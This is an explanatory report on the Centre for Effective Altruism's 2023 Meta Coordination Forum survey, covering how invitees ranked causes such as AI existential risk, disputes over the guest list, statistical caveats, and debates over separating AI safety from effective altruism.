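# The Meta Coordination Forum 2023 Survey: How Effective Altruism Leaders Ranked AI Risk and Other Causes

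## The 2023 forum and how its survey was run

The Meta Coordination Forum (MCF) is an invitation-only meeting for people who lead or fund community building in effective altruism. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs it, usually once a year. CEA surveyed invitees before the 2023 meeting, and respondents on average wanted about 47% of the movement's resources to go toward reducing existential risk from AI. The reliability of that figure depends on who answered and under what conditions.

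Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and carry out the ways of doing the most good with a given amount of money and time. Its members call the problems they could work on cause areas, such as global health, farm animal welfare or AI risk. Direct work addresses a problem itself, for example by handing out malaria nets. Meta work builds communities and fields, or compares causes.

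An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential. Many people in EA believe advanced AI and engineered pandemics pose such risks. AI safety is technical and policy work meant to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Like most work on existential risk, it usually counts as a longtermist cause, one people pursue mainly for its effect on the long-term future.

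The Centre for Effective Altruism and Open Philanthropy recur throughout this report. The Centre organises the EA Global conferences, runs the EA Forum (the movement's main discussion site) and supports local groups. In its plans for 2020, the Centre for Effective Altruism (2020) described its task as helping to build "a community of people acting on altruistic, impartial, truth-seeking principles". Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was the largest funder of EA work in 2023. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026) still lists it as the largest single funder of meta charities.

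### Why CEA called the meeting

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the effective altruism movement's largest donors. A jury convicted him of fraud on 2 November 2023, the day before CEA published the survey results. Thomson, Dalton and Justen (2023), in *Announcing the Meta Coordination Forum 2023*, wrote that the crisis had "eroded trust within and outside the EA community". Their other reason was that public discussion of AI had grown rapidly, which changed the prospects of various policy and recruitment projects. They thought many programmes needed to reconsider their strategy.

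The forum's stated goal was to help people in meta work make better plans for the next two years. Experts would brief attendees on the main cause areas, the group would debate questions of strategy, and a closing session would rank project proposals and find someone to take responsibility for each. Earlier forums had emphasised building trust more. After FTX collapsed, the organisers spoke of "calibrated trust" instead and warned readers that an invitation did not prove that someone was trustworthy.

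The organisers did not expect the forum to produce a single grand strategy. Attendees would make their own decisions and probably still disagree on many of the same things afterwards, and they expected most people's plans to undergo only second-order changes. But Thomson and colleagues conceded that CEA might have an interest in playing the event down, since that would invite less scrutiny. They wrote that the forum would bring together many of the people who make decisions in meta work and could further entrench them in their roles.

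The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had also promised a public list of projects that nobody had taken on, but it dropped the idea in December 2023. Its overview of the event, *Meta Coordination Forum 2023* (2023), explains that the organisers' earlier posts had drawn little attention and that they lacked the time to check the list with project owners.

### From Leaders Forum to Meta Coordination Forum

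CEA held the first of these meetings in 2016 and called it the Leaders Forum. It invited about 100 people and 62 came, according to a CEA reply in the discussion under Gertler's *EA Leaders Forum* (2019). In 2017, CEA focused the event more on the movement's health and direction, and invited fewer people.

People have questioned the guest list since the event's early years. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, surveyed attendees of the August 2017 forum. In the comments on its *Survey of leaders in the EA community*, a respondent whose organisation worked between animal and far-future causes questioned how well the sample represented the community's leaders.

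By 2019 CEA largely agreed. That year Amy Labenz, who ran the event, drew up a longlist with suggestions from outside advisers. She, Julia Wise and Max Dalton voted yes, no or maybe on each name, and Labenz made the final call. Dalton, by then CEA's executive director, wrote under Gertler's post that the result was probably biased by the staff's own networks. He thought a fairer description of the attendees was "some people who CEA staff think it would be useful to get together". CEA's *Mistakes we've made* says that, over time, invitations had gone disproportionately to organisations with a longtermist worldview or a focus on global catastrophic risks, and that CEA should have stopped using the word "leaders". This history makes it harder to tell from a survey of attendees how far AI risk dominates leaders' priorities, because a guest list that leans towards longtermism will produce longtermist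 averages whatever the movement's other leaders think.

The name changed in 2020, when the pandemic moved the event online. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA's 2020 Annual Review* (2020) records a Virtual Coordination Forum of 30 people on two topics, EA's relationship to longtermism and EA's target audience. The EA Forum's topic page, *Meta Coordination Forum*, dates the present name to 2022, but *CEA’s events team* (2021) already uses it for a meeting of 40 people in September 2021. Dalton placed the next forum in July 2022, four months before FTX fell, so the 2023 forum was the first since the collapse. Solar's *Meta Coordination Forum 2024* (2024) reports that 39 people attended the 2024 forum near Santa Cruz, California.

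### The 2023 guest list

For the 2023 forum, CEA aimed to invite a group "roughly representative of the meta work that is going on", as divided between effective giving (raising money for highly effective charities), the promotion of EA principles, and community-building around existential risk. To choose guests, the organisers consulted Claire Zabel and James Snowden and took suggestions from the first people they invited. Zabel and Snowden oversaw grants for EA community-building at Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, Zabel on the longtermist side and Snowden on the global health and wellbeing side.

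Thomson and colleagues expected 43 people to attend and named 31 of them. The other twelve preferred not to be named. The list included Zabel and Snowden; Alexander Berger, who led Open Philanthropy; Lewis Bollard, who ran its farm animal welfare programme; William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of the movement; Ben West, then CEA's interim managing director; Oliver Habryka of the discussion site LessWrong; and Joey Savoie of Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new charities.

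The survey's respondents differed slightly from the forum's attendees. CEA sent the survey to the 45 people it had invited by early August, and later also named 31 of them. Savoie appears only on the public list of attendees, and Peter McIntyre appears only on the list of survey invitees.

### How the survey worked

Of the 45 invitees, 41 (91%) answered the survey, most of them in early August 2023, about a month before CEA publicly announced the event. About 40 people attended the forum in the San Francisco Bay Area in late September. CEA published a summary of the answers on the EA Forum on 3 November.

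The questions covered how to divide resources among causes and between direct and meta work, the lessons of FTX, mistakes the community might be making, and the relationship between EA and AI safety. Respondents gave percentages for some items and rated their agreement with others on a scale from 1 to 7. They could also add comments. Only 23 of the same 45 people answered a separate anonymous survey, which covered topics including how far their organisations defer to Open Philanthropy.

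Two other surveys accompanied these. One included many of the same questions and was open to anyone in the community until 17 September; 36 people replied. The other gathered the views of 19 AI safety experts to inform the invitees.

Not everyone answered every question. CEA received 38 replies on how to divide resources among causes and 29 on whether the case for community-building depends on advanced AI being far off. The missing replies hardly matter for the resource question, because AI risk's average share would still have been about 39% if all seven missing invitees had given it nothing.

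A more serious problem is that some respondents felt rushed, because CEA had told them the survey would take about 30 minutes, which it later called a significant underestimate. The organisers warned that the answers were indicative of people's beliefs but probably not their most considered views. Some of those views might also have changed by November, and most respondents spoke for themselves rather than for their employers.

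CEA often used large language models to summarise respondents' written comments, with prompts that varied by question. Staff checked and edited most of the summaries but still expected some errors. The summaries don't affect the averages, but a phrase such as "a few respondents suggested" is less precise evidence than a mean with a sample size, and a summary can oversimplify the reasons someone gave for a number.

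### Objections to the guest list

The announcement of 10 September drew a long discussion, much of it about who was missing.

James Özden asked whether Bollard was the only one of the 43 who worked mainly on animals. He said he would be surprised if animals made up so small a share of EA's meta work, a little over 2%, and listed several organisations that could have sent someone, including Animal Charity Evaluators and Animal Advocacy Careers. Jonas Vollmer, an attendee, replied that hardly anyone on the list did meta work for a single cause, and that he knew of many people in AI safety meta work whom CEA had not invited either. His reply is a fair answer to the suspicion that CEA had singled out animal advocates for exclusion. It is less reassuring about the survey, because people whose jobs span several causes can still strongly favour one, and nobody in the exchange gave a breakdown of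 which causes the guests favoured.

James Herbert, who helped run the Dutch national organisation, objected that he saw nobody on the public list who organised national or regional groups. Patrick Gruban of EA Germany, which had over 100 members and supported 27 local and university groups, agreed that this perspective was missing, though he accepted that a small forum could not include every sub-group. Dalton answered that CEA had invited a few people who worked on the ground, and pointed to Anne Schulze and Kuhan Jeyapragasan. Herbert replied that Schulze co-directed Effektiv Spenden, a German organisation he did not regard as a community-building group, and that he believed Jeyapragasan had stopped running Stanford's EA group around 2021. Jeyapragasan said he had since spent most of two years building EA and AI safety communities at Harvard and MIT, with more of his effort on AI safety,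 and granted that this differed from running a city or national group.

Caleb Parikh, another attendee, asked why past experience of such work would not be enough. A regional organiser who posted as Rockwell argued that it goes out of date quickly, because regional leaders hear from ordinary members all the time and their picture of the community had changed a good deal within months. Herbert added that he could find only two people on the list with experience of community-building outside the English-speaking world, while about 40% of respondents to a 2022 survey of the movement lived in countries where English is not the main language. Dalton acknowledged that CEA might have struck the wrong balance. The next year's public list, in Rodriguez, Thomson and Labenz's *Announcing the Meta Coordination Forum 2024* (2024), included Gruban.

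People disagreed more sharply about the withheld names. Guy Raveh objected to people directing important decisions "from the shadows" and thought the past year's scandals had shown the need for oversight. Stephen Clare thought the benefits of publishing every name were fairly low and said some people could have strong personal reasons to stay private. Vaidehi Agarwalla supposed that the main reason was reputation, because an open link to EA after FTX could hurt someone who had to deal with outsiders. Raveh answered that such people could stay away. When he raised the matter again in 2024, a CEA organiser replied that some people with valuable input would stay away, which would make the event worse.

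Because 14 of the 45 invitees are anonymous, outsiders cannot work out what share of the invitees worked mainly on AI, so they cannot tell how much of the survey's support for work on AI risk came from people already committed to it.

### What the answers can support

CEA told readers to treat the results as the average opinion of the people who had accepted an invitation, not as the view of EA or of its leaders. The survey is a good record of that group's opinions because nearly everyone in it answered. Their opinions matter because they run many of the movement's main programmes and award much of the funding for them.

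CEA did not draw the 45 at random from EA leaders or from the wider movement, so the results can't be generalised to either group in the usual way, and a margin of error around the averages would be meaningless. The choice of attendees also complicates comparisons between years. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that surveyed the next forum, cautioned in its *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey* that CEA had picked the 2024 attendees with branding and funding in mind, and that an apparent change of opinion since 2023 could come from a change in who attended.

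An average of opinions also cannot settle how EA should divide its resources. When CEA first showed attendees the results, it advised them not to put much weight on the allocation figures because it did not consider the group to be experts in comparing causes.

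## How respondents would divide resources among causes

CEA asked invitees what rough percentage of resources "the EA community (broadly construed)" should devote to each of six areas over the next five years. It defined the areas by whom or what the work should serve, so a group that recruits researchers into AI safety counts towards AI risk, even though recruiting is meta work.

Thirty-eight people answered. CEA normalised their answers, which usually means scaling each person's figures to add up to 100%, and then averaged them for each area. The standard deviation (SD), given here in percentage points, measures how far individual answers spread around that average.

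| What the work should serve | Mean share | SD |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing existential risk from advanced AI | 47% | 18 |
| Humans in the near term, for example through work on global poverty | 14% | 11 |
| Non-human animals in the near term, for example on farms | 12% | 9 |
| Reducing existential risk from pandemics and biotechnology | 12% | 6 |
| Improving the long-term future by other routes | 9% | 7 |
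| Reducing existential risk by routes other than AI or pandemics | 7% | 5 |

On average, respondents would give about 65% of resources to existential risk. AI accounts for about 71% of that, or slightly less than half of all resources. AI's share is 3.4 times that of the next largest area, humans in the near term. People and animals alive now or soon would get about 26% in total. The means add up to 101% because of rounding.

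Few respondents explained their figures. Of the four who commented on AI safety, some defended giving it a large share of resources, while others thought the field should probably separate from EA. Three people wanted more work on the long-term future beyond preventing catastrophes. One of them asked what would still need doing if researchers had solved AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

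Two others wanted EA to engage more with outside experts. One thought closer ties between pandemic preparedness and established institutions could produce valuable work without using scarce EA resources. A respondent could therefore consider pandemics a grave threat and still give them a small percentage, because other people might pay for the work. The shares measure what respondents wanted from EA, which can differ from how important they thought each problem was.

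### How secure AI's lead is

CEA did not adjust for the seven invitees who gave no answer on causes, but readers can calculate from its published figures how much their answers could have changed the result.

The 38 answers for AI average 46.6%. If the seven of the 45 invitees who didn't answer had all given AI 0%, the mean would be about 39%, and if they had all given it 100%, the mean would be about 55%. Even if all seven had given everything to near-term work to help humans, AI would still lead that cause by 39% to 27%, and it would take thirteen such people to erase the lead.

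A few extreme answers can also make an average misleadingly high, but a median is never more than one SD from the mean, so at least half of the respondents must have given AI 29% or more. That is about twice the average share for humans in the near term.

These checks say nothing about people CEA did not invite, but within the group AI's lead is secure.

CEA's figure for how much respondents disagreed about existential risk as a whole is less reliable. CEA reported a standard deviation of 28.5 for the 65% total, far above the figure for AI alone. If the answers followed a bell curve, the group would be deeply split, with about one respondent in six wanting existential risk to get less than 37% of resources.

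The 28.5 looks like a mistake. The SDs for AI, pandemics and other existential risks are 17.6, about 6 and about 5, and they add up to almost exactly that number. But SDs add in this way only when answers move in perfect step, so that everyone who gives more to AI also gives proportionately more to pandemics and to other existential risks. The correct rule uses the variance, which is the square of the SD:

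Var(A + B + C) = Var(A) + Var(B) + Var(C) + 2 × [Cov(A, B) + Cov(A, C) + Cov(B, C)]

The covariance, Cov, measures how much two sets of answers rise and fall together. If the three sets of answers were uncorrelated, every covariance would be zero and the SD of the total would be √(17.6² + 6² + 5²), or about 19. The true value could be lower, because respondents were dividing a fixed 100%, so anyone who gave more to AI had less left for everything else.

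The fixed total also limits how large the SD for existential risk can be. Whatever a respondent withheld from existential risk went to near-term humans, animals or other work on the long-term future, so the combined share for those three areas must have the same SD as the share for existential risk. The three areas have individual SDs of 11, 9 and 7. Even if their shares were perfectly correlated, the combined SD would be only about 27, or at most 28.5 if all three figures had been rounded down as far as possible. The published SD for existential risk therefore almost certainly overstates how much the group disagreed about it.

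### Ambiguities in the question

The word "resources" covers both money and people's working time. Two respondents objected that the right split for funding differs from the right split for labour, and one of them contrasted funding with the roughly 1,000 most engaged members of the movement. The two splits could differ a lot, because malaria nets cost a lot of money but need few EA staff, whereas AI safety research depends more on scarce specialists. Someone who wanted AI to have 30% of the money and 60% of the people might have averaged the two and answered 45%.

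In its 2019 survey, CEA defined resources by telling people to think of some fraction of Open Philanthropy's funding, possible gifts from other large donors, and the skills and influence of the 1,000 or so most engaged people. The 2023 question as published had no such definition. In Rethink Priorities' survey of the 2024 forum, the detailed question on causes covered only "financial resources".

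"The EA community (broadly construed)" is vague too. It could include a researcher at an AI company who came to the field through a student group but no longer has contact with EA. It could also include all of Open Philanthropy's budget, or only the part that its EA-minded staff direct. Elsewhere in the survey, several respondents said their answers depended on whom CEA meant by "we".

CEA also gave no estimate of how EA currently divided its resources. Several respondents raised this when they split resources between direct and meta work, and it affects the cause question just as much. Someone who answered 47% for AI wanted a large increase if they believed it already received 30%, but a cut if they believed it received 55%. The average therefore doesn't show how many invitees wanted AI's share to grow. Justen, Base and Li avoided this problem in the organisers' separate survey of AI safety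 experts by telling them to assume that 30% of EA's resources already went to AI safety.

The organisers stressed that the group lacked expertise in comparing causes. This is a good reason to doubt that 47% is the right share of resources for AI risk, but little reason to doubt that respondents favoured roughly that share. The organisers also warned of confusion about which work belonged in which category. This makes the exact percentages less certain, but it seems unlikely to explain the 33-point gap between AI risk and near-term humans.

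### Direct work and meta work

CEA separately asked how to divide resources by type of work, and 37 people answered. On average, they wanted 68% (SD 14) to go to direct work, 23% (SD 12) to building communities and fields, and 8% (SD 6) to cause-prioritisation research, which compares causes.

On average, respondents gave a little under a third of resources to meta work as a whole. A few suggested a cap of around 25%, about seven points below the average answer, so that EA would not seem to spend a disproportionate amount on itself. A couple wanted more money and staff for community-building, including for CEA, 80,000 Hours and student groups. Respondents mostly worked in meta organisations and so had some interest in a high figure for meta work, yet they assigned two-thirds of resources to direct work.

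Five respondents said they found it hard to tell the two kinds of work apart, and CEA gave AI policy advocacy as an example. A campaign that persuades a legislature to require safety tests for AI models acts directly on the risk, but it may also bring officials and new recruits into the field, which is the purpose of field-building. Respondents who wanted the same campaigns could therefore have given quite different percentages, so some of the spread in the answers probably reflects labelling rather than real disagreement.

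Several respondents pointed out that direct work also helps a field grow because it excites people, trains them and produces data that others can use. Another noted that the case for meta work depends heavily on direct work, because recruiting people achieves little unless they go on to do something useful. One respondent thought the EA community should change substantially before anyone recommended how to divide its resources.

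The questions about types of work and causes are hard to combine because they classify cause-prioritisation research differently. In the first, it is a form of meta work. In the second, CEA listed it as an example of other ways to improve the long-term future. Research comparing global health charities with farm animal charities fits the meta category well but does not clearly belong to any of the six causes. A few respondents stressed that cause-prioritisation research was highly valuable but said it might need fewer resources than other work.

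The two sets of averages also cannot show how much direct work on AI the group wanted. Multiplying 47% by 68% gives 32%, but that is correct only if respondents wanted the same mix of direct and meta work in every cause. Someone who thought AI safety mainly lacked trained people might have wanted far more field-building there than in global health.

### Cause X

CEA also asked respondents for the probability that some cause should receive over 20% of the community's resources but currently gets little attention. People in EA call such a cause "Cause X".

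MacAskill (2016), in *Moral Progress and Cause X*, argued that people in every generation had accepted terrible wrongs as normal. Aristotle devoted his life to ethics and never saw that slavery was wrong. MacAskill thought it very unlikely that the present generation had found all of its moral problems. He used "Cause X" for a major problem that people had not yet clearly conceptualised, or had given low priority for bad reasons. CEA's 20% threshold is a narrower test, because a problem could be among the most important in the world even if a fifth of EA's money and people could not be put to good use on it.

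Thirty-one people answered in 2023, with a mean of 26%, a median of 10% and an SD of 29. At least 16 of them said 10% or less, so the other 15 must have averaged about 43% or more. The mean is therefore a poor summary of a group divided between people who thought a large oversight unlikely and people who thought it a serious possibility.

Estimates had been higher at the 2019 Leaders Forum, where CEA received 25 answers with a mean of 42.6% and a median of 36.5%. A quarter of the answers were 70% or higher, and about a quarter were below 20%. The drop since 2019 does not show that EA's leaders had become more confident in their list of causes, because the two groups differed, both were small, and many people struggled to say what the question meant.

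Three people declined to answer in 2023 because of the definitions. Respondents complained that CEA had set no time frame and had not explained what "little attention" meant or how broad a cause should be. Some expected a neglected cause to be easier to find in the future, particularly if AI had transformed the world. Others thought EA had already searched so carefully that it was unlikely to have missed a crucial cause completely.

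Answers can depend heavily on how broadly a "cause" is defined. One respondent in 2019 put the chance of finding new angles within a broad cause such as "making AI go well" at over 70%, and thought that these could become fields of their own, but put the chance of finding another cause as large as EA's top few at under 25%. CEA left this reply out of its average because it could be read as several different numbers. Another respondent that year gave 10%, explaining that new causes would probably turn up but that EA was unlikely to become sure enough of one to give it a fifth of its resources.

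CEA concluded in 2019 that 20% was probably too high a bar. No option in that year's list, which divided work on AI by how soon advanced systems might arrive, had averaged 20%. CEA said it would consider a lower figure if it asked again, but it kept 20% in 2023. That year, AI risk was the only one of the six areas above the bar, so a Cause X would have had to deserve a larger share of resources than respondents gave, on average, to all of global health and poverty.

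Respondents in 2023 also suggested specific causes. Three proposed digital sentience, the possibility that computer systems have experiences that matter morally. Two proposed whole brain emulation, which means reproducing a brain's workings in software. Two more named the governance of a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Invertebrate welfare, wild animal welfare, war and international relations, and reforms to promote economic growth got one mention each. Seven of the eleven suggestions concerned digital minds or the world after AGI. Much of that work would fall outside the 47%, which covered only existential risk from AI, so the figure may understate how much attention respondents wanted for AI in a wider sense.

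The organisers had asked for a paper on such subjects before the forum. *Memo on some neglected topics* (2023) covers the moral value of AI systems, the risk that AI-driven persuasion derails human debate, and the difficulty of governing a world where AI makes the economy grow explosively. It rates these topics as comparable to alignment in importance and more neglected, but probably harder to make progress on. It estimates that people in EA had done less than ten person-years of work on the derailment of human debate that took very rapid technological change into account.

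The memo also discusses a strong objection: if researchers solve alignment, AI systems could work on the remaining problems far more easily than people can now. Its main reply is that some problems may arise before AI can help with them. For example, AI could become very persuasive before it becomes good at protecting people from persuasion. There may also be too little time to act on AI's help. Even with excellent AI advice, countries might be unable to agree on a system of global governance within a month.

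MacAskill discussed many of the same topics in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), which he based on a memo for that year's forum. He wanted EA to add AI welfare, AI rights, space governance and several other areas to its established causes. He suggested that perhaps 15% of people in EA should work mainly on areas outside the classic ones, rising to 30% or more over time. At that level, the new areas combined would pass CEA's 20% threshold for people, though not necessarily for money, but few would come close individually.

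## Views on AI safety's place in effective altruism and on community strategy

Respondents, who as a group would give AI risk 47% of EA's resources, also leaned towards keeping EA and AI safety separate as communities. CEA asked invitees to rate their agreement with six statements about this relationship from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). A mean near the midpoint of 4 can mean that the group is indifferent or split. The standard deviation (SD) helps distinguish the two, since it would be 0 if everyone answered 4 and 3 if half answered 1 and half answered 7.

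| Statement | Mean | SD |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety work should include many more people who are not into EA, as global health and animal welfare do | 5.7 | 1.4 |
| Most EA outreach should discuss AI safety as a cause area | 5.6 | 1.2 |
| Most AI safety outreach should avoid presenting EA ideas or assuming EA frameworks | 5.4 | 1.2 |
| The top 20 universities should have separate EA and AI safety student groups | 5.4 | 1.3 |
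| Some EA principles should become a core part of the AI safety field | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| "We" should promote AI safety ideas more than other EA ideas | 4.5 | 1.5 |

CEA saw relatively strong consensus on the top four statements, though each had some dissenters, and no clear consensus on the other two. Rethink Priorities found that by 2024 agreement had fallen significantly only on promoting AI safety above other EA ideas, though the guest list had also changed.

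Respondents generally wanted EA groups to tell newcomers about AI safety, but wanted AI safety groups to recruit people without first teaching them EA.

This is compatible with giving AI a large share of resources, because the resource question was about which causes the work should serve and left open who should do it. If an EA donor pays for a university course on AI safety whose students never hear of EA, the money counts towards AI's share, but the course brings nobody into the movement. Global health already works this way. A commenter on the EA Forum estimated that EA spent $400 million on it in 2021, compared with nearly $70 billion of development assistance for health from all sources. By that estimate, EA's part was under 1%, and a donor can want to spend heavily on malaria without expecting most malaria workers to be effective altruists.

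MacAskill, one of the invitees, wrote in a comment on *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, a critique of student groups, that EA should put significantly more resources into AI safety. He also thought AI safety should have its own movement, because he feared it would "end up eating EA".

### Arguments over separation

MacAskill pointed out that global health and farm animal welfare had their own movements before EA took them up, whereas AI safety developed largely within EA and the overlapping rationalist community. He argued that separate institutions for AI safety would give EA more room to ask how to do the most good without always giving the same answer. He thought EA would still be valuable if AI progress slowed, if AI safety stopped being neglected, or if the case for it turned out to be wrong in important ways.

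Other invitees said that conflating EA and AI safety could harm both, and that EA's view of AI safety was too narrow and left out some obviously good work. Another invitee, Niel Bowerman of 80,000 Hours, raised a reputational concern after FTX. He thought that grouping many causes under one label made bad publicity for one more likely to spread to the others. Koehler (2023), in *On focusing resources more on particular fields vs. EA per se*, quoted this remark but did not find it a strong reason to move away from EA, since open argument about which causes matter most is part of what attracts people to the movement.

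Recruitment was a more practical reason to separate AI safety from EA. *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB*, a June 2023 post, reported that graduate students and professors had engaged much more with AI safety groups than with groups focused on EA or existential risk. Separation might also benefit people who work on other causes. Barnes (2023), in *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, wanted EA and AI safety to grow into new areas rather than into each other. In the replies, several people worried that those who worked on global health would drift away if EA felt dominated by AI, since they had many other places to go.

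Opponents of separation thought it would weaken the habits that led EA to AI safety. One commenter, who had come to prioritise AI safety through EA principles, told MacAskill that pushing such people's work out of EA would be "anathema to the movement". This commenter also feared that AI would dominate EA, but wanted to prevent that by investing more in EA's fundamentals.

Koehler, also an invitee, favoured a modest shift towards particular fields but gave several reasons to keep investing in EA. People in a broad movement find it easier to ask whether a whole field is a good idea. They also switch fields more readily, so they can keep moving from less pressing problems to the most pressing ones. If EA split into separate fields, the initial division of people and money would matter much more because it would be harder to correct. A researcher who replied to Koehler added that an organisation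 devoted to one cause has little incentive to conclude that the cause has become less important, because the organisation has to raise money for it.

Zachary Robinson, an invitee who later became CEA's chief executive, offered his own career as an example. In *CEA will continue to take a "principles-first" approach to EA* (Robinson, 2024), he describes a friend who tried for years to interest him in AI safety without mentioning EA, and failed. He took it seriously only after he joined Open Philanthropy and spent many hours with people who shared his principles but ranked causes differently. This is one person's experience, so it doesn't establish how common this route is, but recruiting for AI safety alone would miss people who take it.

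These objections apply more to a complete split than to the separate student groups that invitees favoured. A student can join both an EA group and an AI safety group, and a commenter who supported separate AI safety conferences expected many of their attendees to keep coming to EA conferences.

The argument also depends on how soon transformative AI arrives. MacAskill wrote under Koehler's post that a movement devoted to AI safety looks better if transformative AI is less than ten years away. He wrote that EA looks better if it is more than 30 years away, because EA can change its recommendations as the world changes and its recruits have time to recruit others. As a point in favour of EA groups on campus, he added that most 18-year-olds would need at least five years, half of a ten-year window, before they could contribute much to AI safety.

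Ben West of CEA doubted that adaptability mattered more when AI was far off. He argued that if the first sentient language model appeared only a year before humanity locked in its values, EA could persuade people to switch to working on digital sentience. If the gap were a century, the subject would probably become an established field without EA's help.

CEA asked invitees how much the case for EA community-building depended on a significant probability of "long" timelines, meaning later than 2040. The 29 answers averaged 3.2 (SD 1.3), slightly below the midpoint of a seven-point scale. Several respondents said the answer depended on the kind of community-building, and that bringing experienced people or new donors into AI safety could reduce risk even if only ten years remained.

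### Building fields or building EA

Invitees leaned slightly towards building particular fields, such as AI safety or global health, rather than EA itself (4.7, SD 1.4). They leaned against replacing all of CEA's large annual conferences with events on specific causes (3.1, SD 1.6).

In March 2023 Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy convened a small working group on cause area focus. *Update on cause area focus working group* names seven members, all of whom later appeared on CEA's list of survey invitees. The group rated how far EA should rebalance its outreach towards specific causes, on a scale where 5 meant no change and 10 a complete shift. Most answers were from 6 to 8, though one person answered 3.

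The working group agreed that CEA should replace one of its three annual conferences with one on existential risk or AI, mainly to learn from the experiment, but only three of eight respondents wanted to replace all three. The invitees' score of 3.1 is therefore not evidence that they opposed a conference on AI. Robinson notes that CEA later tested the idea with an EA Global on global catastrophic risks in the San Francisco Bay Area.

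Six of the eight also agreed that much EA outreach problematically understated how much it was motivated by concern about existential risk. This suggests that people who wanted AI safety to recruit separately might still want EA outreach to discuss it, partly to avoid misleading newcomers about what the organisers cared about.

### AI safety experts and other community members

CEA sent a companion survey to 54 AI safety experts at organisations including OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but only 19 answered. Eleven of the respondents worked on governance and eleven on technical research, with three doing both. CEA described their average answers as the views of AI safety experts "who are well-known to experienced CEA employees".

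Respondents were asked what share of EA's talent and money should go to AI safety over the next one to two years, assuming that it already received 30%. Those who answered directly gave figures from about 20% to about 100%. The question allowed for the resources to be spent by people and organisations not close to the EA brand. One expert leaned towards 25% because they found the field's current use of extra resources unexciting, but thought better uses might justify going above 30%. Another could imagine anything from slightly less than the current amount to everything, depending on how much work was robustly good.

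The experts also disagreed about urgency. About eight thought the field should pace itself because it would have good opportunities for the next five to ten years, while others thought the next few months or the next two years were especially important.

Most of the AI safety experts agreed that organisations that wanted to contribute to AI safety should drop their EA branding, and most supported separate student groups at the top 20 universities. Like the invitees, they were divided on whether to promote AI safety above other EA ideas and whether to make EA principles central to the field. Despite supporting separation, they viewed EA's influence favourably on average. Fourteen of them rated whether engaging with EA made equally talented people's AI safety work better or worse, and the mean was 4.9. They credited EA with good reasoning and sensible prioritisation, but some said it could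 steer promising researchers into abstract or unproductive work. CEA warned that it was less likely to know experts who thought EA made the work worse.

The survey of the wider community is even weaker evidence, because it drew only 36 self-selected replies and CEA advertised it only in its announcement of the forum. Michel Justen, one of the organisers, thought the results were probably unrepresentative and later wished that CEA had publicised the survey more. Community respondents averaged 4.1 (SD 1.6) on the question about building fields rather than EA, compared with 4.7 for the invitees. The gap is less than half an SD, and the announcement, which attracted many critics of the guest list, may also have attracted unusual respondents.

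Their comments on AI raised many of the same points as the invitees' comments. Seven wanted AI safety and EA to remain distinct, and four proposed separate infrastructure, such as an equivalent of CEA for AI safety. Five wanted EA to keep supporting AI safety with resources and mentorship. Others said AI safety should be treated like any other EA cause, or complained that its dominance made EA difficult for people who worked on something else.

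### FTX, steering and feared mistakes

CEA asked whether EA should accelerate on its current course ("rowing") or correct the course ("steering"). The mean was 4.5 (SD 1.6), slightly towards steering, with some support for both extremes. Among those who favoured steering, five wanted EA to return to its original principles or improve its reasoning, and three wanted separate brands or groups for AI safety and longtermism. Two respondents thought faster growth made little sense until EA had a clearer direction.

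Respondents rated the change in their own work after FTX at an average of 4.2 (SD 1.7) on a scale from 1 (no change) to 7 (very significant change). They thought the average attendee should change by about as much (4.0, SD 1.5). Seven people mentioned better governance, including more varied funding and stronger systems for whistleblowers. Six wanted EA to prepare for crises, and five wanted it to vet leaders and funders more carefully.

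Respondents moderately agreed that EA had a leadership vacuum that someone needed to fill (4.8, SD 1.6), but the statement combined two claims. At least one respondent thought the vacuum was real but that nobody should fill it, and that leaders should instead be more open about how decentralised EA is. Others wanted more leadership but doubted that the right people were available. Respondents agreed slightly more consistently that people in EA should engage more with established institutions and less with one another (4.9, SD 1.2).

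CEA also asked what mistakes EA might be making. Three respondents feared that EA was shifting its resources too heavily towards AI safety, while another feared that it was not adjusting enough to AI progress. These fears are compatible, since EA could move too many people into the field while keeping plans that rapid progress had made obsolete. Others worried that EA trusted AI companies too much, or that it would become irrelevant if managing transformative AI required cooperation with people outside the movement.

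The replies about FTX conflicted more directly. Three people thought EA was learning too little from the collapse, and three thought it was overreacting to setbacks. CEA did not ask everyone to rate each worry, so these counts show only which ones came to mind. Three respondents mentioned a swing towards AI, but some of the other 38 may have shared that worry.

### Deference to Open Philanthropy

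Three invitees named relying too much on Open Philanthropy as a mistake, and several community respondents raised the same concern. MacAskill's *Decision-making and decentralisation in EA* (2023) estimates that Open Philanthropy allocated around 70% of the funding for EA movement-building.

In the separate anonymous survey, CEA asked how much respondents' organisations ended up deferring to Open Philanthropy when setting priorities, from 1 (no deference) to 7 (total deference). The 23 answers averaged 4.4 (SD 1.6). Answers to the same question about CEA averaged 2.1 (SD 1.3). Because 22 of the 45 invitees did not answer, the Open Philanthropy mean for all 45 could have been anywhere from 2.7 to 5.7.

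Deference matters for the allocation results because agreement is stronger evidence when people reach their views separately. If 38 people each study the causes and favour a large share for AI, their separate mistakes will tend to cancel out in the average. If many of them rely on one funder's judgement, they will share its mistakes, and averaging will not remove them. A standard formula gives the number of independent opinions that would be as informative as a group of n people whose errors are equally large:

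Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between two people's errors. If ρ were zero, the 38 answers would count as 38 independent opinions, but if it were 0.2, they would count as between four and five. Nobody has measured ρ for this group, so the example shows only how quickly shared errors reduce the value of extra respondents. The more the respondents' errors overlapped, the weaker the 47% would be as evidence that AI deserved that share.

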